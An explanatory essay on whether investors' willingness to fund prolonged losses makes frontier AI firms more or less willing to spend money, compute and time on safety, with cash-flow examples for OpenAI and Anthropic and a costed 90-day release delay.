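# How investor tolerance for prolonged losses shapes safety spending at frontier AI firms

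## What investor patience could do to safety, and the terms needed to discuss it

Frontier AI firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Some of these firms have spent far more than they earned for years, and investors have covered the difference because they expect the eventual leader to earn very large profits. Loss tolerance is how large a loss investors will finance, and for how long, before they demand profit, cut funding or replace management. It is an open question whether high loss tolerance makes a firm more or less careful with dangerous technology, and economics offers reasons for both answers.

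When a firm has finished a model, it can release it now or test it for three more months. During those months the firm still pays for staff and computing, while customers who would have paid for the new model pay nothing or pay a rival. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines the meeting at which a firm decides, where the safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall that quarter. Sharma advises boards to have the finance chief work through a 90-day delay before they approve any launch, including which computing bills would continue, what the firm would still owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the firm could hardly use its right to delay.

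### Losses, cash and where the money comes from

How long a firm can wait depends on its cash, and headline losses are a poor guide to its cash. The following example covers one quarter at an invented firm, with all amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Operating result | Net result | Change in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments from customers | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Salaries, electricity, rented chips | −90 | −90 | −90 |
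| Shares given to staff as pay | −30 | −30 | 0 |
| Rise in the value of convertible notes | 0 | −300 | 0 |
| Total | −20 | −320 | +10 |

The operating loss of $20 million is the cost of running the business minus its revenue. Shares given to staff count as a cost, although no money leaves the firm. The net loss of $320 million also counts everything else, such as interest, taxes and changes in the value of what the firm owes. Yet the firm ends the quarter with $10 million more in the bank than it started with.

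Nearly all of the gap comes from the convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can turn into shares. When investors grow more confident in the firm and its shares rise in value, the right to take shares instead of repayment also becomes more valuable, and the firm may have to record that increase as a loss. This happened on a large scale at Anthropic, which had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 but an operating loss of $693 million and a positive operating cash flow of $3.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026).

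Cash burn, which is cash paid out minus cash taken in, can also exceed the operating loss. Suppose the invented firm buys $60 million of chips outright and expects them to last five years. Accountants spread the price over those years, so the purchase adds only $3 million a quarter to the operating loss, but the firm pays the full price at once. Its cash burn for the quarter is now $50 million. If it holds $600 million and keeps burning cash at that rate, its runway, the time before it needs new money, is twelve quarters, or three years.

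The delay also shortens the firm's runway, by about two and a half months if the finished model would have earned $40 million in its first three months. The loss is greater if a rival signs the customers in the meantime, because the firm then goes on losing revenue after the release.

A firm that cannot cover its costs from sales can raise money in several ways, which require different amounts of patience from investors. Debt must be repaid on a schedule, with interest, however badly the firm is doing. Equity is a share of ownership that the firm does not promise to pay back, so the investor gains only if the firm pays out profits or the share rises in value. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for equity if the firm does well. In an initial public offering (IPO), a firm sells shares to the general public for the first time, as Anthropic did in November 2026. After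 that, any shareholder who loses patience can usually sell on the next trading day.

Slack means the money or compute that a firm could redirect and still meet its obligations. Compute covers the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, run and study AI models. If the invented firm has already promised most of its $600 million to the owner of a data centre, its runway looks long but it has little slack.

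### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending covers everything a firm gives up to reduce harm from its models, and it has three parts.

Money and staff are the most visible forms of safety spending. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines which of the model's abilities could help someone carry out a cyberattack, according to Sharma's report on the company's prospectus, the document a firm must give to people buying its shares. That team's salaries are safety spending in the everyday sense.

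Compute is a separate cost because a firm cannot always buy more of it at short notice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models each firm as dividing its compute between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer, so compute used for safety is unavailable for the other two. In the illustrative baseline, capability research takes 50 percent, customers 45 percent, and safety 5 percent. Gan also assumes diminishing returns, so a firm that quadruples its safety share to 20 percent accumulates safety knowledge only one and a half times as fast, and it must take the extra 15 points from customers or capability research. These numbers are assumptions, not measurements of any firm, but they show why a safety team with a generous payroll may still lack the compute it needs.

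A firm can also give up time or revenue by delaying a model, restricting who may use it, or withholding it. Anthropic put off training a new base model for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The prospectus also warns investors that safety measures may slow the company's progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

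This last part is the hardest to measure because a firm's accounts record salaries but not the sales it lost by waiting a month. It may also be the largest part, since a month's revenue from a leading model can exceed the annual cost of a safety team. A firm can therefore spend generously on staff and compute while refusing to delay, and an outsider who counts only researchers would think it cautious.

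### Two hypotheses and a third possibility

The idea that patient investors' money pays for caution can be called the slack hypothesis. The concept of slack comes from Richard Cyert and James March, who studied how firms make decisions. They defined it, in a passage quoted by the management scholar Osamu Suzuki, as the gap between the resources an organisation has and the payments it must make to hold its coalition together. A firm with no slack has to release its model to pay wages, but a year of spare cash would let it finish testing first. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley et al., 2010) lists protection from outside shocks and more room to experiment among the benefits that researchers have claimed for slack.

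Safety work needs patient investors more than most spending does, because its return is distant and often invisible. Nobody pays a firm for an accident that did not happen. Public companies must show investors progress every quarter, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years.

If the slack hypothesis is right, we should expect firms with more patient funding to test for longer, delay releases more often and spend more on all three parts of safety. Their safety spending would rise after they raise money. Firms with less patient funding would release early and, when cash runs short, cut safety work before work that brings in sales.

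According to the race hypothesis, investors accept years of losses because they hope to own the firm that wins the prize, which is the extra value a firm gains by finishing ahead of its rivals rather than behind them. Such investors can be very patient about profit but quite impatient for the firm to get ahead. A three-month delay that doesn't hurt the firm's finances may still let a rival take the lead.

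Managers may spend the money on growth even without pressure from investors. The economist Edith Penrose argued that slack drives growth because managers are eager to put idle resources to use, as *Swinging a double edged sword* (2010) recounts. At a frontier AI firm, the obvious use is a larger training run. Once the firm has signed a long contract for the chips, the slack is gone and it needs revenue from the next model to pay for them.

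Research on ordinary companies does not settle which account is closer to the truth. Bradley et al. describe mixed results on whether slack helps performance, which researchers have partly reconciled by fitting a curve instead of a straight line. Suzuki describes "mixed and confusing" findings on whether slack makes organisations more willing to pursue risky and uncertain research. Even clear findings would apply only partly to AI safety, because these studies concern growth, performance and innovation. In that literature, a firm that spends spare money on bolder experiments counts as a success, but the experiment could as easily be a more dangerous model as a better safety test.

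If the race hypothesis is right, firms with more patient funding should train larger models, leave shorter gaps between releases and give safety a smaller share of their compute. Firms with less patient funding should advance more slowly, because they can spend little more than their customers pay them. They might even have a commercial reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which businesses build products on an AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. These businesses will pay more for access to a safer model, so the provider invests in safety to earn the higher fee. Competition among them generally raises that investment further. However, this incentive covers only the harms that customers bear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties who have no contract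 with the provider, and a catastrophe would mostly harm such people.

Evidence from the same firm can support both hypotheses, depending on whether one measures safety spending in dollars or as a share of total spending. Suppose a firm spends $1 billion a year, including $50 million on safety. Patient investors then provide new money, and it spends $10 billion a year, including $100 million on safety. Its safety budget has doubled, but the share has fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent. Which figure matters depends on whether danger grows with capability spending. If each new generation of models needs more testing than the last, the firm may be less safe than it was, even with the doubled budget.

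A third possibility is that the source of a firm's money matters little compared with competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. That holds whether the money comes from venture investors, public shareholders or a profitable parent company. On this view, a firm's caution should change when a rival catches up, not when the firm closes a funding round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people in an artificial race chose between safe and unsafe development, falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. An experiment with invented stakes is weak evidence about a company with a board and lawyers, but it does isolate the effect of position in the race.

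Competing firms need not race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, describes two profit-maximising firms that can each pause or advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. In one outcome, firms that are level with each other both pause as long as their models are not too far ahead of what is known to be safe, and both race once they pass that point.

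Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much competition matters. It follows three firms through the period in which AI systems go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, by 0.083. The firms still refuse to slow down, so they must expect to lose at least as much from the delay as they would gain from the lower risk. Gan finds that the wish to have profits sooner and the fact that rivals bear part of the risk together account for only 0.0075 of that loss, so the contest for the prize must account for the rest.

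Two features of the model weaken what looks like strong support for the view that competition matters most. First, Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make the firms race at the assumed speed, so the contest's large role is just what the model's other factors left unexplained, not an independent finding. Second, the firms' payoff excludes income from customers, so no firm in the model can run out of money, which in effect assumes unlimited loss tolerance. The model therefore cannot show what would happen if investors refused to pay for the race, and patient money may be what lets so many firms compete at such a pace.

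The three views are hard to tell apart in practice because investors are most patient when the potential payoff looks largest, which is also when rivalry is fiercest. A firm that raises a great deal of money and then speeds up may be responding to either. It is more informative to compare firms that face the same competition but are funded differently. Google can pay for its AI models from the profits of an established business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors, and all three face the same rivals. If they behave alike when safety work would slow them down, the source of their funding probably matters less than competition. Cases in which one firm loses funding while its rivals keep theirs are rarer, but they give more direct evidence of the effect of patience itself.

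## How the losses are financed and how long the money would last

Frontier AI firms compete for many of the same customers but finance their AI work in very different ways. The phrase "prolonged losses" fits OpenAI best, because the company burns large sums every year and relies on investors to replace them. Anthropic has reported enormous losses, but its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026. Google and Meta pay for AI with profits from older businesses. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a rocket business but also raised a very large sum from the public in 2026.

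### OpenAI

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to about $13.1 billion in 2025, but it lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It burned only about $8 billion in cash that year but expected to burn far more in later years. The table below combines three successive forecasts from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* with the latest figures from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Amounts are in billions of dollars, and a minus sign means cash burn.

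| Year | Forecast in early 2025 | Forecast in third quarter of 2025 | Forecast in early 2026 | Forecast in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | not reported |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | not reported |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | not reported |

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn $39 billion from 2026 to 2028 and then turn cash-positive. A year later it expected to burn $218 billion and to turn positive only in 2030. The cash inflow it predicted for 2030 hardly changed, so investors would have to cover a burn more than five times as large for about the same result. The forecast rose partly because the cost of running models for customers quadrupled in 2025, when demand exceeded OpenAI's plans and it had to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice.

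OpenAI's forecasts kept changing during 2026. It told investors in February that its compute would cost about $600 billion, but in July it gave a figure of $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In the same July presentation, it projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, whereas the early-2026 forecasts add up to $179 billion for those years. Stan nevertheless calls the July figure an improvement, presumably on a higher forecast made in between.

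OpenAI's December forecast mostly moves its cash burn earlier, raising the combined total for 2026 and 2027 only from $82 billion to $85 billion. However, the lower burn forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to about $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). Early in 2026, OpenAI had expected 2027 revenue of only about $62 billion. If revenue came in at that level and costs did not fall, it would burn $83 billion that year. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $10 billion and its operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

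### Anthropic

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter to $17.0 billion, after growing 144 percent in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The firm had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion. Nearly all of the difference came from the rising value of its convertible notes and similar instruments. The operating loss includes a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations by staff. The other main cause of the operating loss was $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

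Anthropic had a net loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, but its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026). In the third quarter, it lost $23.3 billion while its operations brought in about $2.6 billion of cash.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's earlier losses. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, cites a $42 billion loss in 2025 and concludes that the company remains far from profitable. But most of that loss cannot have come from running the business. Dina relays a *Financial Times* finding that Anthropic's operating losses over its whole life were smaller than OpenAI's $13.5 billion operating loss in a single quarter.

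At the end of June, Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Anthropic reported $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, but that figure includes an unused credit line.

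Anthropic depends on growth because its compute contracts oblige it to pay for capacity in future years. Its purchase and lease commitments come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion of the commitments are under arrangements that include a right to terminate or that start only if certain conditions are met. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed amounts.

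Anthropic's customers have promised far less in return. Most pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. It told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

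### SpaceX, Google and Meta

SpaceX raised $85.7 billion when it listed in June 2026. It can draw on its rocket business as well as new shareholders. It also earns money from a rival, Anthropic, which rents capacity from it for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Google and Meta can run their AI work at a loss for years and still make a profit overall, so neither needs to persuade a new investor before each large training run. For them, loss tolerance means managers and existing shareholders accept lower profits than the company could otherwise earn. Google also has income from Anthropic, a competitor that has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud.

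### How patient each kind of money is

Investors who buy equity in a firm cannot ask for their money back if its losses continue. Anthropic, for example, raised $65 billion this way in a private round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. But a firm that keeps losing money must keep finding new investors, and if they refuse, the patience of existing investors is little help. OpenAI is having this difficulty now. Early in 2026 it was negotiating a round of more than $100 billion at a valuation of around $750 billion. In December it was still trying to close a round that it had cut to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and it had extended the deadline for investors. Borrowing instead would be costly, because none of the major agencies has rated OpenAI's credit, as Dina reports.

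Whether investors in convertible notes want their money back depends on the value of the firm. Suppose an investor lends $100 million and may exchange the loan for two million shares. At $83 a share, the shares are worth $166 million, so the investor will take them and the firm will never have to repay the loan. At $30 a share, they are worth only $60 million, and the investor will prefer repayment. The firm then owes cash just when new shares are hardest to sell. Anthropic is a long way from that position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers its notes effectively converted already.

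Suppliers also invest because the firm may spend the money on their chips or cloud services. Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft were reportedly joining OpenAI's large funding round in early 2026, and Amazon and Microsoft also had long-term contracts to supply it with computing. A supplier can tolerate a poor return on its shares if the firm keeps buying from it. It would lose little if the firm delayed a model's release by three months, since the firm would keep paying for its chips, but a great deal if the firm decided to train smaller models.

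Funding from suppliers can also come with a deadline. In July Amazon still had $15.0 billion to provide under a facility that expires 30 months after a "liquidity event", according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the facility is for Anthropic and a stock market listing counts as a liquidity event, it would expire around May 2029.

Compute commitments bring in no cash, but they work partly like a loan, because the supplier builds and equips the data centre at its own expense and the AI firm pays for it over many years. They give a loss-making firm the least leeway of any source of funding, since some require payment even for capacity the firm does not use. Sometimes another company takes on part of the risk. Cape Fear Advisors describe a separate company that bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion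 of that debt, so for that portion the lenders do not have to rely on Anthropic's ability to pay.

The SpaceX contract is more flexible, because either side can cancel it on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic planned a long pause, it could give notice at the start and stop paying after three months. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, could also cancel and use the capacity for its own models.

### The Anthropic listing and the fall in AI shares

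Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 per share, but demand was strong enough for the company to charge $83. The offering raised $93.5 billion, and a private sale of shares alongside it raised another $26 billion, according to IANS's *Anthropic slides nearly 10 pc after blockbuster IPO debut* (2026). Under the terms in the amendment, the company, rather than existing holders, was selling nearly all the shares in the offering, so most of the money went to Anthropic.

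Anthropic's share price reached $111 on the first day and closed at $97.17. It fell 8.5 percent the next day (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). On November 24 it dropped below $83. By early December investors valued the company at $1.4 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion at the offer price and hopes of up to $2 trillion in October.

The sale shows that investors were patient about profit, since they paid about 40 times the past year's sales for a firm that had just reported slower growth and an operating loss. The fall in its share price is harder to interpret because other companies' shares fell too. On the day after the listing, SpaceX and Nvidia each lost about 6 percent, and the chipmakers AMD and Marvell each lost more than 8 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) links the decline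 to worries that AI spending was not producing returns quickly enough, but also to political obstacles to data centres and the turmoil over Nvidia's leadership. A few days of trading is not enough to distinguish impatience with AI losses from a reaction to the scandal at Nvidia.

Analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive about Anthropic after its shares fell below the offer price, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. The research firm Intropic estimates that funds that track a share index could buy up to 30 percent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. These funds will hardly respond to news such as a delayed model, because they keep a company's shares as long as it remains in the index.

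The fall took no money from Anthropic, which had already sold its shares, but it matters more to firms that still have to raise money. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved, and many AI and infrastructure companies have put off their own listings until 2027. So in November 2026 investors would still pay for years of expected growth, but they had become more selective about the price. No firm announced a long safety delay, so how investors would react to one remained unknown.

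### What a 90-day delay would cost

Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model for 90 days and loses one quarter's revenue growth as a result. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 47 percent again, from $17.0 billion to $25.0 billion, the delay costs $8.0 billion in revenue that quarter.

The table adds the payments that would continue, in billions of dollars. It assumes that customers pay in the quarter they use the models, and that one-fourth of the $69.8 billion due within a year falls in these 90 days. It also assumes that other cash costs stay at $4.7 billion, roughly the third-quarter total excluding compute, shares for staff and the donation charge.

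| | Release on time | 90-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +25.0 | +17.0 |
| Compute commitments | −17.5 | −17.5 |
| Other cash costs | −4.7 | −4.7 |
| Change in cash | +2.8 | −5.2 |

Anthropic has at least $220 billion, counting $122 billion in June and more than $100 billion from the listing. The delay would use a little over 2 percent of that, or under 5 percent if Anthropic also had to rent another $5 billion of short-term compute.

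Anthropic would keep losing revenue after the first quarter, because it would remain a quarter behind where it would have been. Over a full year it would lose about $62 billion of revenue if growth continued at 47 percent a quarter. That is unlikely, since Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. If revenue instead rose by $5.4 billion each quarter, as it did in the third quarter, the year's loss would be about $22 billion, and Anthropic could afford either amount.

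Anthropic would run out of cash only if its revenue stopped growing for good. Its compute commitments rise to an average of about $29 billion a quarter between late 2027 and the end of 2030. If revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter, Anthropic would burn about $240 billion by the end of 2030, slightly more than the cash it has now. The money would last until some time in 2030, or longer if Anthropic could cancel some of the contracts.

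The delay could damage Anthropic's competitive position long before the company ran out of cash. If a rival won a fifth of Anthropic's revenue during the delay and kept it, Anthropic would lose $3.4 billion in revenue every quarter, or more than $40 billion over three years. Shareholders could lose more, and faster, because a 5 percent fall in the share price would cost them $70 billion.

OpenAI has less room for delay. Its forecast that revenue will triple in 2027 implies growth of about 32 percent a quarter, so a 90-day delay would cost it about $3 billion in the first quarter. If it stayed a quarter behind throughout 2027, its revenue for the year would be $80 billion instead of $105 billion. If its costs didn't change, it would burn $65 billion instead of $40 billion. The extra $25 billion is more than the funding round it is struggling to close.

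Whether OpenAI could pay for the delay depends on its cash balance, which it does not have to publish because it is a private company. It began 2026 with about $40 billion. If it raised $100 billion from investors during the year and burned $45 billion, it would enter 2027 with $95 billion, enough to absorb the delay with $30 billion left. If it raised only $50 billion, with the same burn, it would enter 2027 with $45 billion. That would just cover its planned cash burn for the year, but with the delay the money would run out around September.

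OpenAI would then need new investors after a year in which it had missed its revenue forecast and perhaps lost customers to rivals. The price they offered would depend on how far it had fallen behind, so losing ground to competitors could quickly leave it short of cash. Google and Meta could fund the same delay from their profits, so they would risk only their competitive position.

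## Why investors accept the losses, and whether AI will have one winner

OpenAI is asking investors to cover losses that it expects to continue until 2030. Investors may reasonably agree, even if they think they will probably lose their money, as long as the company would be valuable enough if it succeeded.

### The bet as an expected value

The expected value of a bet is the chance of winning multiplied by the amount won. Someone who pays $20 for a one-in-four chance of receiving $100 tomorrow has made a good bet, because its expected value is $25. The bet looks worse if the $100 takes four years to arrive. An investor who could earn 20 percent a year on equally risky bets elsewhere would expect $20 to grow to about $41 by then, so an expected $25 is not enough.

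The table applies this reasoning to OpenAI's early 2026 forecast that it would burn $218 billion before turning cash-positive. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Forecast burn | Growth by 2030 at 20 percent a year | Value needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 25 | × 2.07 | 51.8 |
| 2027 | 57 | × 1.73 | 98.5 |
| 2028 | 85 | × 1.44 | 122.4 |
| 2029 | 51 | × 1.20 | 61.2 |
| Total | 218 | | 333.9 |

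If OpenAI were certain to succeed, the investors who supplied this money would need a stake worth about $334 billion in 2030. If it has a one-in-four chance of succeeding and is otherwise worthless, their stake would need to be worth about $1.3 trillion on success. The earlier cash burn in the December forecast raises these figures to about $346 billion and $1.4 trillion, assuming the burn in later years stays the same.

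The example treats the new investors as if they would own the whole company, but they would share it with existing shareholders. In December OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. For shares bought at that valuation to return 20 percent a year, the existing shares would have to be worth $2.6 trillion in 2030. The burn from 2027 to 2029 adds about $250 billion, for a total of about $2.8 trillion. With a one in four chance of success, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $11 trillion if it succeeded. The price of the existing shares therefore matters far more than the burn. Anyone who pays that price and wants 20 percent a year must either think success is much more likely than one in four or expect OpenAI to be worth a lot even if a rival wins.

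Investors supply money in stages and can stop, whereas the example also assumes that they promise it all at the start. Suppose that by the end of 2027 everyone can see whether OpenAI will succeed. Investors lose the money for 2026 and 2027 three times out of four, so success has to repay it four times over, which takes about $601 billion. They supply the money for 2028 and 2029 only if OpenAI is succeeding, so that money needs to earn its return only once, which takes $184 billion. The value they need if OpenAI succeeds therefore falls from $1.3 trillion to $785 billion. The right to stop makes a long period of losses much easier to accept, but it also gives investors a reason to keep checking whether the firm is still likely to win.

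### Why venture funds accept long odds

A venture fund buys shares in young private firms and hopes to sell them years later at a much higher price. A fund might put $5 million into each of 20 firms. If twelve fail, seven return the original investment, and one pays back 50 times the investment, the fund turns $100 million into $285 million, with $250 million coming from a single firm. If it had backed another failure instead of that firm, it would have got back only $35 million. Missing the winner costs the fund far more than backing another failure, so its managers look for firms that could become enormous, even if most of them won't.

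The payoff can be even larger. The University of Michigan turned an early $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

The fund in the example can lose no more than $5 million on any one firm, whether the firm simply goes bankrupt or does great damage first. That limit matters more in AI than in most industries. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The public would bear any damage beyond what the firm and its insurers could pay, and that excess would not change the fund's return.

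Investors who buy in late have smaller potential returns. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in early December, when the company was worth $1.4 trillion, could make 50 times their money only if its value reached $70 trillion. Such buyers can realistically hope for a few times their money, so they need more confidence that the profits will arrive.

Many investors also own shares in several of the competing firms. Overlapping groups of sovereign wealth funds and institutions back Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to The Next Web. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals gains little when a customer moves from one to the other, and loses if the two start a price war. Such an investor should worry less about which firm comes first than a founder does, because a founder's wealth is mostly in one firm. But most of these investors have little influence on their own. At least 100 venture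 firms hold shares in Anthropic, and apparently none holds more than 5 percent (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*).

### A large market need not have one winner

In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates how large the company's business would have to be by 2030 to justify its $965 billion valuation in May. For investors to earn 12 percent a year, Anthropic would have to be worth about $1.5 trillion by then. If its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, taxes and equipment, grew by 3 percent a year from that point, the company would be worth roughly 11 times its annual free cash flow, so it would need $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow in 2030. Rolfes assumes that Anthropic could keep 30 to 35 cents of each dollar of revenue as free cash flow, which means it would need revenue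 of $345 billion to $450 billion.

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Anthropic would need $540 billion to $700 billion of revenue in 2030 under Rolfes's method, scaled up in proportion to that valuation. That is eight to ten times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

AI firms encourage investors to think the market is big enough. Anthropic's prospectus valued the world's knowledge work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, and SpaceX had claimed an opportunity of $28.5 trillion in its own, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. These figures measure what the work is worth today, which is much more than AI firms could charge for it. If AI did a tenth of the work at a tenth of today's cost, customers would pay $400 billion a year. Anthropic could justify its May valuation by winning nearly all of that market, or by sharing a market several times larger.

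How much it costs to finish second depends on which of those two routes applies. Suppose two firms will together be worth $2.7 trillion. Amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| | Leader | Runner-up | Prize for finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared market | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Winner-take-all market | 2,600 | 100 | 2,500 |

The total is the same in both rows, but a mistake that lowers a firm's chance of finishing first by ten percentage points costs it $30 billion in the shared market and $250 billion in the winner-take-all market.

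High valuations don't show which of these markets investors expect, because two firms can both be valued highly even if only one will survive, as long as nobody knows which. How one firm's value changes when the other has bad news is more informative. In a winner-take-all market, a setback for Anthropic should make OpenAI more valuable. Rolfes expected a bad disclosure by either company to count against the other as well, which fits a shared market better. So does OpenAI's trouble with its valuation after Anthropic's shares fell in November. But this evidence is weak, because doubts about demand for AI would hurt both firms even if only one could win.

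Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* calls a winner-take-all market unlikely because most institutional investors will spread their money across the big AI firms. That is a reason to expect several firms to find funding, but it doesn't show that several will find enough customers.

### What could drive out the other firms

Economies of scale favour the largest firm because training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Anthropic, for example, spent about $159 on research and development for every $100 of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about $60 a year later, according to Parekh. Its research spending rose roughly fivefold in that time, but its revenue rose about fourteenfold. A rival with the same research budget and a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would spend about $600 for every $100 it earned.

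Yet Anthropic had recently been the small rival itself. Its revenue was $376 million in the first quarter of 2025, a year in which OpenAI averaged more than $3 billion a quarter. By the third quarter of 2026 its revenue had overtaken OpenAI's, although Anthropic's figure is somewhat higher because it includes the share that cloud companies keep when they sell its models. Investors had paid for research that Anthropic's sales could not yet fund. Investors' tolerance for losses therefore makes economies of scale less of a barrier to smaller firms, and helps keep more firms in the race than sales alone would. If investors became less patient, the barrier would matter much more.

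Experience may also lower a leader's costs. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of total output, a firm that has produced eight times as much as its rival has doubled three more times and has costs about half as high. Anthropic makes a similar argument about research. In a video for investors transcribed by Willison (2026), co-founder Tom Brown describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less compute. A fourfold multiplier cuts the compute needed from 100 units to 25, and a second would cut it to about 6. Brown calls the advantage hard to replicate.

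Outsiders can't easily check that claim, and one of Brown's own examples suggests the opposite. Moving Claude to a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model did most of the work for AMD's chips in three days. A rival with a comparable model could now gain in days some of the experience that Anthropic spent years building.

User data could create a similar spiral, in which a firm with a popular model collects more examples of what people want, improves the model faster and attracts more users. Search engines have long benefited from this. In AI, the effect has not been strong enough to protect the firm with the larger consumer business. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI gets 50 to 60 percent of its revenue from consumers, while Anthropic gets about 80 percent from businesses. Yet in June 2026 Anthropic led OpenAI by 69.2 percent to 58.6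 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability. Consumer chats may be the wrong data for improving a model's programming, so the spiral could still operate within a single line of business.

Rolfes has more faith in switching costs, the expense and trouble of moving to another supplier. Rolfes estimates that benchmark leads halve every 6 to 12 months, so Anthropic's lead of 10.6 points would shrink to between 3 and 5 points within a year. But companies have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into their systems for software testing and regulatory compliance, so replacing it would involve more than choosing another model. Rolfes estimates that existing customers spend at least 40 percent more each year.

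Customers have ways around these obstacles. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 percent in 2023. A company that already buys through one of these marketplaces can try a competing model without finding a new supplier. Axios reported that some companies were also looking at cheaper models and weighing more carefully which tasks justified the expense.

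New spending seems to move quickly when model quality changes. Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's for the first time in May 2026, but its growth slowed sharply in the third quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a run of Claude models that users disliked and to OpenAI's impressive Astra model. Anthropic's revenue still kept rising, so OpenAI's improvement did not cause customers to leave en masse. Switching costs seem high enough to keep existing customers for a while, but too low to guarantee a firm's growth the next year.

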